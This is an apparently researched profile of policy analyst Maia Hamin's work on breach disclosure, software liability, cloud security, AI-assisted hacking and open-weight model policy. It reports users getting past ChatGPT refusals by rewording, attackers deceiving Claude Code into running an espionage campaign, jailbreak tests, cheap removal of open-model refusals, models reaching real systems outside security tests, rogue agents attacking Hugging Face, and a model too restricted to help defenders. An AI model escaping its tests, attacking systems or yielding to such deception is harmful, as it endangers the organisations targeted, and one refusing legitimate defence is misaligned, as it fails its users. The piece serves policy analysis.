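# Maia Hamin on AI security, agent vulnerabilities and open-model policy

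## Maia Hamin's career and writing on software security

Maia Hamin is a software engineer turned policy analyst who moved from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, to the technical staff of the US government's artificial intelligence (AI) testing body. Her main documents on AI are *Hacking with AI*, a February 2024 report with Stewart Scott on whether generative AI helps hackers, and an August 2024 issue brief on open models and on AI as a part of larger software systems. Her government work includes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the standards agency NIST and a series of tests on AI agents. She has also written about ordinary software security, including who must disclose a hack and who should pay for it. Nearly all of this work was co-written or published under an institution's name, so this report attributes a view to Hamin only where her name is on the text.

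Generative AI systems produce text, code, images, audio or video on request; large language models are the kind that produce text and code. A safeguard is training or filtering meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters. An industry definition in Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) describes models that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as email, a browser or a code interpreter that takes several steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which Hamin co-authored, gives the examples of an agent that sorts a user's email and one that fixes a bug in a codebase.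 The software supply chain is everything external that a piece of software depends on: components, tools and distributors, and for AI also the models, the datasets and the code that loads them.

### From Palantir to the AI Safety Institute

Hamin earned a degree in computer science at Princeton, where she did undergraduate research in cognitive science and machine learning and, according to DFRLab's staff biography, *Maia Hamin*, ran a humor magazine. She then worked as an engineer at Palantir, a data-analysis company with government and private clients. Her team, Privacy and Civil Liberties, built software to implement privacy and data-security protections. She next joined Senator Ron Wyden's staff through a fellowship from TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, and worked on legislation and oversight in cybersecurity, privacy and AI. She was then an associate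 director at the Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative, a cybersecurity policy group.

The biographies give no dates for any of this. The Initiative published a brief by Hamin on 14 June 2023, and Lawfare, a site on law and national security, still introduced her as associate director on 20 June 2024, in the podcast episode *What Can Be Done to Improve Cloud Security* (Pell, Hamin and colleagues, 2024). She later went on leave from the Council for an assignment at the US AI Safety Institute under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow staff for a limited time from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. The DFRLab biography uses the institute's old name, which the government dropped in June 2025, so she most likely moved between the summers of 2024 and 2025.

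Hamin seems to have left the Atlantic Council rather than remained on leave, since its page on her now calls her a "Former Associate Director". The latest dated evidence of her post at CAISI is the March 2026 paper by Dziemian and colleagues, which lists her affiliation as "US CAISI". It is unclear whether she was still there at the end of 2026, and whether the loan had become a regular government job.

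The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department to define the risks of AI systems and advise on reducing them, according to Pub K Group's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. Its remit now centers on voluntary agreements with developers and on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It has also expanded to include assessing foreign rivals' systems and resisting "burdensome" regulation abroad.

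That wording comes from NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title reflects another name change. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Hamin's known government work predates the order, so the earlier name, CAISI, fits it. The office still has an Agent Security team, which works on agent hijacking, an attack that hides instructions in data an agent reads (NIST, *Careers at CAISSI*).

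### Making companies admit to being hacked

*Who's Afraid of the SEC?*, a brief Hamin wrote alone for DFRLab in June 2023, addresses the problem that companies often have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about losing customers' data. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had proposed that public companies disclose serious cyber incidents within four business days. The four days would start when the company judged the incident "material", meaning likely to matter to a shareholder's investment decision, rather than when it first noticed the intrusion.

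Critics complained that this duplicated a 2022 law under which operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, would have to report incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours. Hamin answered that reports to CISA mostly stay inside government, while SEC filings are public and come in a standard form. SEC filings would also cover many more companies. Of 7,640 companies on the main US exchanges, she counted 1,302 in health care and 2,023 in finance, the sectors with their own reporting duties. Many of the rest had no federal duty to report incidents.

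Her case is that companies have little incentive to invest in security or disclose breaches. Buyers can rarely tell a secure product from an insecure one, so spending on security wins a company few customers. Voluntary disclosure can backfire, because a company that reports a breach looks less safe than a competitor that says nothing. Most state data breach laws cap the penalty for failing to disclose at $1 million or less, many of them far less, while the average US breach costs about $9 million. The comparison is imperfect, since a company pays for the investigation and repairs whether or not it tells anyone. Still, Hamin could point to a 2023 survey in which 72 percent of respondents who had suffered a breach had not disclosed it.

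The more serious objection concerned timing. The security firm Rapid7 warned that if a company announces a breach before containing it, the attackers may steal data faster and delete the logs, and others may copy the attack. An opinion piece on the site of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compared the rule to publishing the details of a crime before the police have solved it.

As a concession, Hamin recommended letting companies delay disclosure while an incident was still under way, for up to thirty days after they had judged it material. She proposed a separate delay, also with a fixed maximum, where the Attorney General or CISA certified a danger to national security. She insisted on limits because companies can abuse open-ended delays. Her example was the credit bureau Equifax, whose chief executive could give Congress few specifics about why it had waited more than a month to tell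 consumers that their data had been stolen. She also wanted later quarterly filings to describe the attacker's path through the company's systems and the timeline of the response, so that researchers could study them.

The SEC adopted a final rule in July 2023. Commissioner Hester Peirce (2023), in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, thought it "better than the proposal" but dissented, arguing that it ignored the limits of the agency's authority and that her colleagues had never explained why they needed it. The dispute reopened when the SEC asked for comments on streamlining corporate disclosure. The cybersecurity requirements drew some of the most contested letters, according to FGS Global's *As SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules change, threats to data security*.

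### Who should pay for insecure software

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed making software vendors legally liable for insecure products. In *Three Questions on Software Liability*, a Lawfare essay of 7 September 2023, Hamin, Herr and Scott are sympathetic to the idea but think its advocates have skipped some hard parts.

One is measurement. Incidents may be rising every year, but so are the number of computers and the amount of code, and nobody has a good way to account for that growth when judging whether security is improving. Without a baseline, lawmakers cannot know whether a penalty is small enough for companies to treat as a cost of doing business or large enough to destroy firms that could have changed.

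After a 2021 breach that affected 76.6 million customers, T-Mobile settled for $350 million and had to spend another $150 million on security. In the first half of 2023 it had two more breaches, one of which exposed information on 37 million accounts. The essay leaves open whether the fine was too small, the money went to the wrong things, or the company had more fundamental problems.

Liability can also follow quite different rules. Strict liability makes a vendor pay for any harm caused by flaws in its product, while a negligence standard makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. The administration favored a safe harbor, which protects a vendor that follows a defined set of secure development practices even when something goes wrong. Hamin, Herr and Scott worry that a safe harbor doesn't account for where the software is used. The same operating system might run a home printer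 or a hospital's patient records, and its maker cannot foresee every use. Vendors also build on other people's components, many of them open source and offered "as is", and it is unclear whether a customer's lawsuit against the final seller would improve security further up the supply chain.

This essay is in some tension with the SEC brief of three months earlier. In the brief, Hamin expected better public information to help buyers choose and so push companies to invest. In the essay, she and her colleagues doubt that regulators could put software security into one digestible format, or that ordinary consumers could use it. The two positions are compatible only up to a point. A record of past breaches is much easier to compile than a measure of a product's current security, and professional risk assessors can read it on a buyer's behalf. But it is little help in judging a new product, and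 no help to a customer who has no practical way to switch.

In January 2024, DFRLab published a longer study, *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, by Hamin, Sara Ann Brackett and Trey Herr, with Andy Kotz. It traces the choices in designing a software liability regime through decades of earlier debate.

### Looking inside the cloud

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computing and software from a provider such as Microsoft or Amazon, makes the information problem worse because customers cannot inspect the provider's systems. In the summer of 2023, the State Department noticed a single alert that led to the discovery of a large espionage campaign against the email of officials working on China, and it had to tell Microsoft, its supplier, about the campaign.

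In *Cloud Un-Cover*, a Lawfare essay of 28 May 2024, Hamin, Herr and Rogers (2024) explain how the attack worked. The intruders stole a years-old cryptographic key that Microsoft should have retired. They could use it to sign tokens, which let a user into an account, and Microsoft lacked the controls that would have exposed these tokens as forgeries. Microsoft also had not put basic limits on what such a key could open, so the forged tokens worked on inboxes at more than twenty organizations. Hamin, Herr and Rogers emphasize the missing basic controls, whereas Microsoft had stressed the skill of its state-sponsored attackers.

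The details came from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that President Biden created by executive order in 2021 to investigate major security failures, modeled on the board that investigates plane crashes. Crash investigators can rely on the aviation regulator to turn their findings into rules, but Hamin, Herr and Rogers note that the cloud has no such regulator. They propose common standards instead of a single agency. They want the White House to press the large providers to share detailed plans of their infrastructure with CISA or the National Security Agency, and they would use FedRAMP, the government's approval process for cloud services, to try out stricter requirements. In return, providers would get a uniform set of rules instead of the current tangle.

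This would provide less public transparency than Hamin wanted from the SEC, because the most sensitive information would go only to the government. That seems reasonable for architectural plans, which could also help attackers, but the result would then depend heavily on what the agency does with them.

In *Future-proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, Hamin, Herr and colleagues (2024) advised Congress that February on how to establish the board in law. All the board's members served part-time alongside other jobs, some of them in the industry under investigation, and the brief suggested a hybrid membership to balance independence against current expertise. The May essay also calls for subpoena power, so that the board could demand answers from a company like Microsoft.

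### What counts as reasonable security

A negligence rule depends on some idea of what a careful company does. Hamin and Isabella Wright looked for one in the records of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and DFRLab published the results in June 2024 as *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*. Congress has never put a single regulator in charge of consumer data security. The FTC has filled much of the gap with a 1914 law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under that law, a company acts deceptively when it breaks its own promises about security, and unfairly when its carelessness causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Companies also have security duties under other rules, including those for federal contractors, which Hamin and Wright discussed in their Lawfare essay of 1 February 2024, *The U.S.'s FAR-Reaching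 New Cybersecurity Rules for Federal Contractors*.

The researchers started with 306 privacy and security cases and kept the 47, from 2002 to 2024, that involved a technical vulnerability or an outside break-in and rested on the 1914 law alone. They read each complaint to identify the practices the FTC had objected to, then checked their reading with keyword searches. Forty-four of the complaints used the word "reasonable" about security. Together, the complaints amount to a rough list of what a company must not do. Some items hardly changed in two decades; in twenty complaints, dated from 2005 to 2024, the FTC faulted a company for storing consumer data without encryption.

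Most cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that usually binds the company for twenty years and requires a security program. For a long time the FTC used nearly the same wording whatever had gone wrong. Then a federal appeals court found its order against LabMD, a medical testing company, too vague to enforce, and later decrees became more specific to each failure.

Hamin and Wright offer these cases as a ready foundation for liability rules. They are better than starting from nothing, but they have limits as a legal standard. A complaint is an allegation, and a company that signs a consent decree does not admit fault, so courts have tested few of these judgments about what is reasonable. The agency also chooses its targets, so the twenty encryption cases cannot show how common that failure is across the economy. There were also only 47 cases in 22 years, or about two a year, which Hamin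 and Wright themselves consider very few chances to set expectations for an industry that changes this quickly.

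## The 2024 report on whether generative AI helps hackers

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models that could seriously threaten national security, for instance by automating cyberattacks. It was unclear whether any model could do that. In *Hacking with AI*, Hamin and Scott (2024) divided the question by task, because hacking involves several different tasks and a model that writes persuasive scam emails may be useless for finding a flaw in a server. For each task, they asked whether AI helped beginners and whether it helped experts.

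### Five phases and two kinds of attacker

The list of jobs comes from ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' methods maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. Hamin and Scott merged its 14 steps into five phases of the attack lifecycle. In reconnaissance, the attacker collects information about a target, such as employees' names and software versions. Gaining access means getting a first foothold, often with a stolen password or through a software flaw. The attacker then escalates privileges and moves laterally, which means acquiring more rights and reaching more valuable machines. Impact is the attacker's goal, such as stealing files or encrypting them for ransom. Evasion of defenses means staying hidden, which matters during most of the other phases.

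AI could help sophisticated attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, break into sensitive and well-protected systems. It could also turn many more novices into passable criminals, and Hamin and Scott doubted that most organizations could withstand a surge of even mediocre attacks. Many companies already fall to simple scams and attacks on unpatched software, and there is little reason to think that criminals have found every opening.

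Hamin and Scott drew on published research, practitioners' accounts and a small experiment of their own. They also compared their conclusions with an assessment that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had released three weeks before their report came out on 15 February 2024. The conclusions were largely the same, although the NCSC did not explain its reasoning in detail in the public version.

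### What the models of 2023 could do

The table gives the findings for each phase. The last column is the report's estimate of how likely a substantial improvement was and how much harm it would do.

| Phase | Help to sophisticated attackers | Help to novices, or with scaling up | Risk from better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Maybe | Yes | Medium: high likelihood, low impact |
| Gaining access by deceiving people | Yes | Yes | High: high likelihood, high impact |
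| Gaining access by finding software flaws | No, but likely to improve | No | High: medium likelihood, high impact |
| Escalation and lateral movement | No | Maybe, but unreliable | Medium: low likelihood, high impact |
| Impact | No | Maybe, but unreliable | Medium: medium likelihood, medium impact |
| Evasion of defenses | No, but likely to improve | No | High: medium likelihood, high impact |

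The report's "yes" for experts who deceive people is based mostly on fake audio and video. Two studies had found that phishing emails written by language models drew fewer clicks than emails by experienced humans. But scammers had already used a fake video of an executive at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, to extract payments. Generated text could help novices more, especially those who did not know the victim's language well.

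The evidence that models could find software flaws was weak. OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 model for writing code, did worse than basic scanning tools. A 2023 study found GPT-3.5 not significantly better at spotting flaws in Java code than a program that guessed from how common each flaw was. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was also less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities. Another 2023 study gave one reason to expect progress, finding that models improved, at least up to a point, when researchers trained them on more examples of flawed code.

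Some of the more alarming published claims had weak support. In one test, ChatGPT answered questions about an organization's internet addresses and software suppliers, but nobody had checked whether the answers were true, and made-up ones would be useless to an attacker. Security researchers had also built malware that requested new code from a model each time it ran, so it had no fixed signature for antivirus software to recognize. One detection product reportedly missed it, but other researchers pointed out that such products check for much more than signatures.

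There was hardly any research on lateral movement. As for impact, models could write the components of ransomware, but a criminal who needed that much help could buy a finished product.

### Four people, one week and GPT-3.5

Most accounts of hacking with ChatGPT came from experts who knew what to ask. In June 2023, Hamin and Scott instead gave hacking exercises to four people, three with no coding experience and one with three years. The acknowledgments name all four, and at least two of them had published on cybersecurity with the Atlantic Council, so the group was not new to the subject.

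The participants played two sets of online games that teach penetration testing, which is breaking into systems with permission to find their weaknesses. In one set, players looked for hidden files on a remote file system, searched them for secrets and sent data out over a connection. In the other, they extracted hidden information from a website by, for example, altering its cookies or uploading a malicious file. Completing each level gave them the password for the next, harder one. On each level, a participant used either ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, or Google and other web resources. Hamin and Scott recorded how long each level took, how difficult the participant rated it and what the participant said about the tool.

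ChatGPT helped most when participants knew what they wanted to do and only needed the command. They found asking it much faster than searching the web, and several liked being able to ask it to explain the code. ChatGPT helped less on open-ended tasks, such as decrypting a file with the right key or using a stolen login to reach another server. One participant found the puzzles far easier with ChatGPT but felt that searching had taught them more about what they were doing.

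ChatGPT generally refused broad questions about breaking into a website or gaining administrator rights, and it refused more often as the levels came to resemble real hacking. Participants usually got past these refusals by rewording the request, which worked more reliably than more elaborate tricks.

Wrong answers were a bigger obstacle. In one of the hardest levels, players saw the code that had scrambled a secret value and had to recover the original. ChatGPT wrote code that undid the steps in the wrong order. It could not run code, but it still stated what the output would be, often incorrectly, and participants disagreed about whether it was running the code. One participant followed a false value for more than an hour, describing it as a "tailspin", and afterwards called the ease of using ChatGPT "a kind of false comfort".

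A footnote gives an example of how hard these errors were to notice. ChatGPT returned a reversed string with 25 of 30 characters in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, where a person would probably look first. Hamin and Scott do not say whether this was the value responsible for the lost hour.

A test of four people cannot establish how much faster ChatGPT makes a novice, and the report omits the times and difficulty scores. It also doesn't explain how the authors decided who used which tool on which level, so the effects of skill, practice and the tool are hard to separate. The exercises were public and built to be solvable, unlike a company's network. The test can show that a beginner sometimes gets a plausible wrong answer and has no means of checking it. It provides little evidence about experts or better models. GPT-4 was already available in June 2023, and by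 publication the results were eight months old. Hamin and Scott recommended repeating the experiment with newer systems.

### Agents that could hack by themselves

Hamin and Scott treated autonomy separately because it is not a step in ATT&CK. Agents are attractive for reconnaissance and gaining access because one person could set many of them to probe different targets at once. Autonomy is also useful for evasion, because defenders often catch intruders by noticing traffic between a compromised machine and the attacker's server. Malware that made its own decisions would need less of that traffic, and might need none if its model were small enough to run on the victim's computer.

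In early 2024 there was no evidence that a model could complete several phases of an attack without human help. In a test of 27 models as agents, GPT-4 did best, succeeding at 42 percent of command-line tasks and 29 percent of web-browsing tasks. Hamin and Scott thought these rates might be good enough for reconnaissance, where a failed attempt has few consequences, but not for a whole attack.

### What governments should do

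The report recommends that testers state which phases a model helps with, how many it can link together, and how it compares both with an expert or the best existing tools and with an unskilled person using easy tools. One overall score would hide the difference between a model that helps beginners send scam emails and one that helps a spy agency find unknown flaws.

Hamin and Scott wanted developers to test each model with and without its safeguards. They wrote that, until developers offer much better proof, policymakers should presume that safeguards do little to reduce the underlying risk. Most of their own participants, who were beginners, got past refusals by rewording their requests, though the refusals did slow them down.

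At the time, no US or British law let the government block a model's release because such tests had found it dangerous. Developers had agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to let governments examine their models, but the commitment was voluntary. Hamin and Scott suggested learning from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires medical device manufacturers to document how they manage cybersecurity risks during design and development. Because the FDA controls access to the market, manufacturers have to show that their testing is adequate, and the agency doesn't have to write a single test that fits every product.

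The comparison helps show who should carry the burden of proof. It is less helpful on what they should have to prove, because a heart monitor has a stated purpose and a general-purpose model does not. Hamin, Herr and Scott raised the same difficulty about safe harbors in their 2023 essay on software liability.

They also wanted the law to give academics, auditors and civil society groups access to the leading models. A company that chooses its own testers may not invite back those who publish bad results. They wanted the government to publish a plan for sharing what developers report to it. Their recommendation on protecting open models belongs with Hamin's later work on that subject.

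To counter impersonation, Hamin and Scott called for a common standard for labeling AI-generated content, but acknowledged that none of the available methods worked well. Detection software was inaccurate. Researchers had broken the proposed watermarks, which also depend on developers abroad choosing to add them and on users of open models not removing them. Certifying authentic recordings might be the most robust method, but cameras, editing programs and social media sites would all have to support it. They proposed more research funding and raised the idea of a tax on AI companies, modeled on pollution taxes, to help pay for it.

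When an AI agent causes damage, the responsible party might be the developer of the model, the developer of the software around it or the user, and an outsider may have hijacked the agent with planted instructions. Hamin and Scott did not say who should be liable, but they wanted governments to decide before the industry adopted the usual arrangement in software, where everyone disclaims responsibility. They also proposed international norms for autonomous cyber weapons and research into ways for bots to identify themselves online, or for people to prove that they are human without giving up their privacy.

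### Three developments that would call for urgent action

Hamin and Scott named three developments that might require more urgent intervention: models that find unknown flaws more efficiently than people or existing tools, fake video that nobody can tell from real video, and models that carry out several phases of an attack by themselves. They called the risk from the last of these "extreme".

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a large real case of chained phases, an operation against roughly thirty companies and government agencies that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that its coding agent, Claude Code, did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. The attackers got around its safeguards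 by lying about who they were and what the work was for. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review.

Claude still did not carry out the attack unaided. It reported stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* notes that some outside researchers questioned how effective the campaign had been, and says that what was new was its speed. The 80 to 90 percent figure is also one company's estimate about its own product, and Hamin and Scott had warned that developers have commercial reasons to overstate what their models can do.

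In 2026, government agencies tested AI models' hacking ability directly, without relying on a company's own account of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network to test models. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, later completed it once in ten attempts in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the US agency Hamin had joined.

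A later test used a much harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

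Models can now chain the phases unaided, at least on a network that no security team is monitoring, though a setup error also gave the models in this test a head start. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured their ability but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. This is one half of the paired test that Hamin and Scott recommended.

Their worry about containing such models has also become a practical one. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

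Models have also become very good at finding unknown flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking ability, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 percent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top tier. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for a model. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra also found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself.

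These results do not compare the model directly with human experts, but the number of repairs suggests that AI has outpaced the older methods. The head of the NCSC said in a speech that large vendors were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing.

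Fake video is harder to judge, because neither the 2025 espionage campaign nor the AISI tests involved any. "Indistinguishable" could also mean either that a video deceives forensic software or that it deceives a busy employee on a video call, which is easier and is all a fraudster needs.

### What they got wrong and what they expected to change

Hamin and Scott had described much of what now looks outdated as temporary. They expected models to get better at finding flaws and evading defenses, and wrote that more reliable code or real autonomy would change their ratings. They gave no dates, though, so their forecast was hard to prove wrong. AISI, which did try to measure the pace, estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's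 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The report's clearest mistake was to rate a substantial improvement in lateral movement as unlikely. In the 2025 campaign, Claude tried stolen credentials across the victims' systems and worked out what each one gave access to. AISI's 32-step exercise, which spans four separate parts of a network, also requires lateral movement.

They also tended to treat existing hacking tools as alternatives to AI, reasoning that a model added little for an expert when good tools were available. But the 2025 attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools and used the model to operate them. The chapter on autonomy describes agents that combine a model with other software, but the ratings for experts in the individual phases mostly compare the model with the tools.

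Reliability turned out to matter less than the report suggested, at least for professionals. The novice in the report lost an hour to a wrong answer because they could not check it. A skilled operator can discard a password that fails, and a spy with thirty targets needs only a few successes.

The report's emphasis on volume has held up well in practice so far. In late November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, across several sectors. The tools gave attackers more speed and scale at lower cost, but no new capability, and none of the weaknesses were new, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

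Evasion remains the least certain of the five phases. Some of Irregular's 22 shorter exercises cover evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. But the AISI network had no defenders to hide from, and Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign by monitoring its own customers' accounts.

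## Open models and AI as part of the software supply chain

Anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's knowledge and retrain it to stop refusing requests, whereas a closed model stays on the developer's servers and customers can only send it requests. In February 2024, Hamin and Scott thought nobody had shown that this difference justified restricting open models (*Hacking with AI*, second recommendation).

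### Who has to prove what

Much of what a hacker wants from a model looks like ordinary work, such as an email, a script that searches for files, or an explanation of some code. Such requests are hard to block without also blocking legitimate users. People had also found many ways around the safeguards on closed models, as most of the beginners in Hamin and Scott's experiment did.

They therefore wanted policymakers to be skeptical when a large lab says its own powerful model is safe to sell but a competitor's is too dangerous to publish. The lab should first show that its filters and training reliably prevent abuse. Until it does, open models' lack of such protections is a poor argument against them.

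They also saw reasons to favor openness. Researchers can study an open model's flaws, and small companies can build on it without paying for every query. Security professionals have generally favored publishing tools that serve both attack and defense, and those tools were still more useful than AI for many hacking tasks.

Hamin and Scott favored openness "absent evidence of a step-change" in how much models help hackers. They wanted the most capable models tested whether or not they were open, with lighter burdens on open developers below that level. They thought a leaked text of the EU's AI Act was largely right because it exempted most open models but not those above a threshold of computing power. They suggested grants and shared infrastructure to help open developers meet testing standards, and public money for research on safeguards that work in open models. They accepted that some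 protections might never work in these models. For example, it was unclear whether an open model could add a watermark to its output that users could not remove.

### Weak protection is better than none

Besides refusing requests, the developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, close accounts and fix a weakness for every user at once. On 14 February 2024, the day before *Hacking with AI* came out, OpenAI reported disrupting state-affiliated hackers who had used its models to research targets, debug scripts and write phishing material.

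Hamin cited that case in *AI in Cyber and Software Security*, an August 2024 DFRLab issue brief she wrote with Jennifer Lin and Trey Herr. According to its author note, she had finished her part before going on assignment to the AI Safety Institute, which dates her move to that summer. The three wrote that open models "foreclose" the monitoring of requests and that the extra risk they pose may grow as capabilities and safeguards improve, but they wanted more research before anyone concluded that open models were significantly riskier. They also thought models were getting better at refusing overtly malicious requests, a more favorable view of safeguards than in *Hacking with AI*, which presumes that safeguards do little.

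The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude is good evidence for monitoring. Anthropic caught it only because the attackers used its platform, according to Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026). If they had run an open model on their own machines, no developer could have seen what they were doing. But monitoring did not prevent the campaign, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

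Models have also become better at refusing malicious requests, at least at some companies. In 2025, CAISI used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, to test models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models tested, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

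Open models can also be trained to refuse malicious requests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, refused most of 30 overtly malicious requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when given ten tasks that involved developing working exploits and had no openly malicious framing. Closed models have the same problem with harmful work that looks harmless, as the attackers who deceived Claude in 2025 showed.

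Someone running their own copy of GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals altogether. NTIA's *Public Safety* noted in 2024 that researchers had done this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

So the labs' protections are more useful than Hamin and Scott presumed, mainly because the labs can monitor how their models are used. That advantage shrinks as open models catch up, because an attacker who can run a comparable model privately has little reason to use a monitored one.

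### How far behind open models are

President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study open models. NTIA received 332 public comments. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published on 30 July, focuses on marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and other technology already pose. NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to track several indicators, including how long open models took to match the abilities of closed ones, and to be ready to act.

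NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this approach. The evidence might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model, and nobody can recall published weights. Hamin and Scott's condition has the same weakness. They also did not say whether a step-change in a closed model would count.

Closed models have made that step, since two from OpenAI broke through the UK institute's hardest test network without human help. Open models are further behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models trailed US ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading US ones.

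GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model only four months older. The strongest closed models were well ahead:

| Model | Weights | Exploit development (ExploitBench) | Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
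| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 capabilities, such as crashing the program or running arbitrary code, that its attacks achieve across all the flaws. Because the model starts with a known flaw, the test does not measure whether it can find unknown ones.

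CAISI ran the US models in these tests without the outer layer of safeguards that ordinary customers face. The table therefore compares what the models can do, which may differ from what an attacker can get them to do. For some tasks, an attacker may find a weaker model that never refuses more useful than a stronger one whose developer might close the attacker's account.

Kimi K3, an open model, has also chained the phases of an attack in the UK institute's 32-step exercise. It succeeded only once, but this suggests that open models are beginning to meet the condition too, some months after the closed ones.

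Hamin and Scott did not say what should happen then, except that any restriction should be based on test results and weighed against the benefits of openness. A US rule on releasing weights would also be limited in practice because Chinese companies make some of the strongest open models, including GLM-5.2.

### The dispute over restrictions in 2026

Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and that Beijing was weighing export controls on AI that could cover open-weight models. Uren said the American motive was to protect investment in US models, which is a different concern from hacking.

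The same day, more than 200 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue against a ban because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also call closed models "not inherently safe", since these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

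The letter contains no test results, and many of its signatories sell products or computing power for running open models. But a recent case supports their position. When rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company found that a US model had too many guardrails to help with its defense and turned to a Chinese open model, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). This problem follows from Hamin and Scott's first point, since a safeguard that cannot tell attack from defense will also obstruct defenders. Developers might solve much of it by giving vetted defenders a less restricted closed model, which the developers could still monitor.

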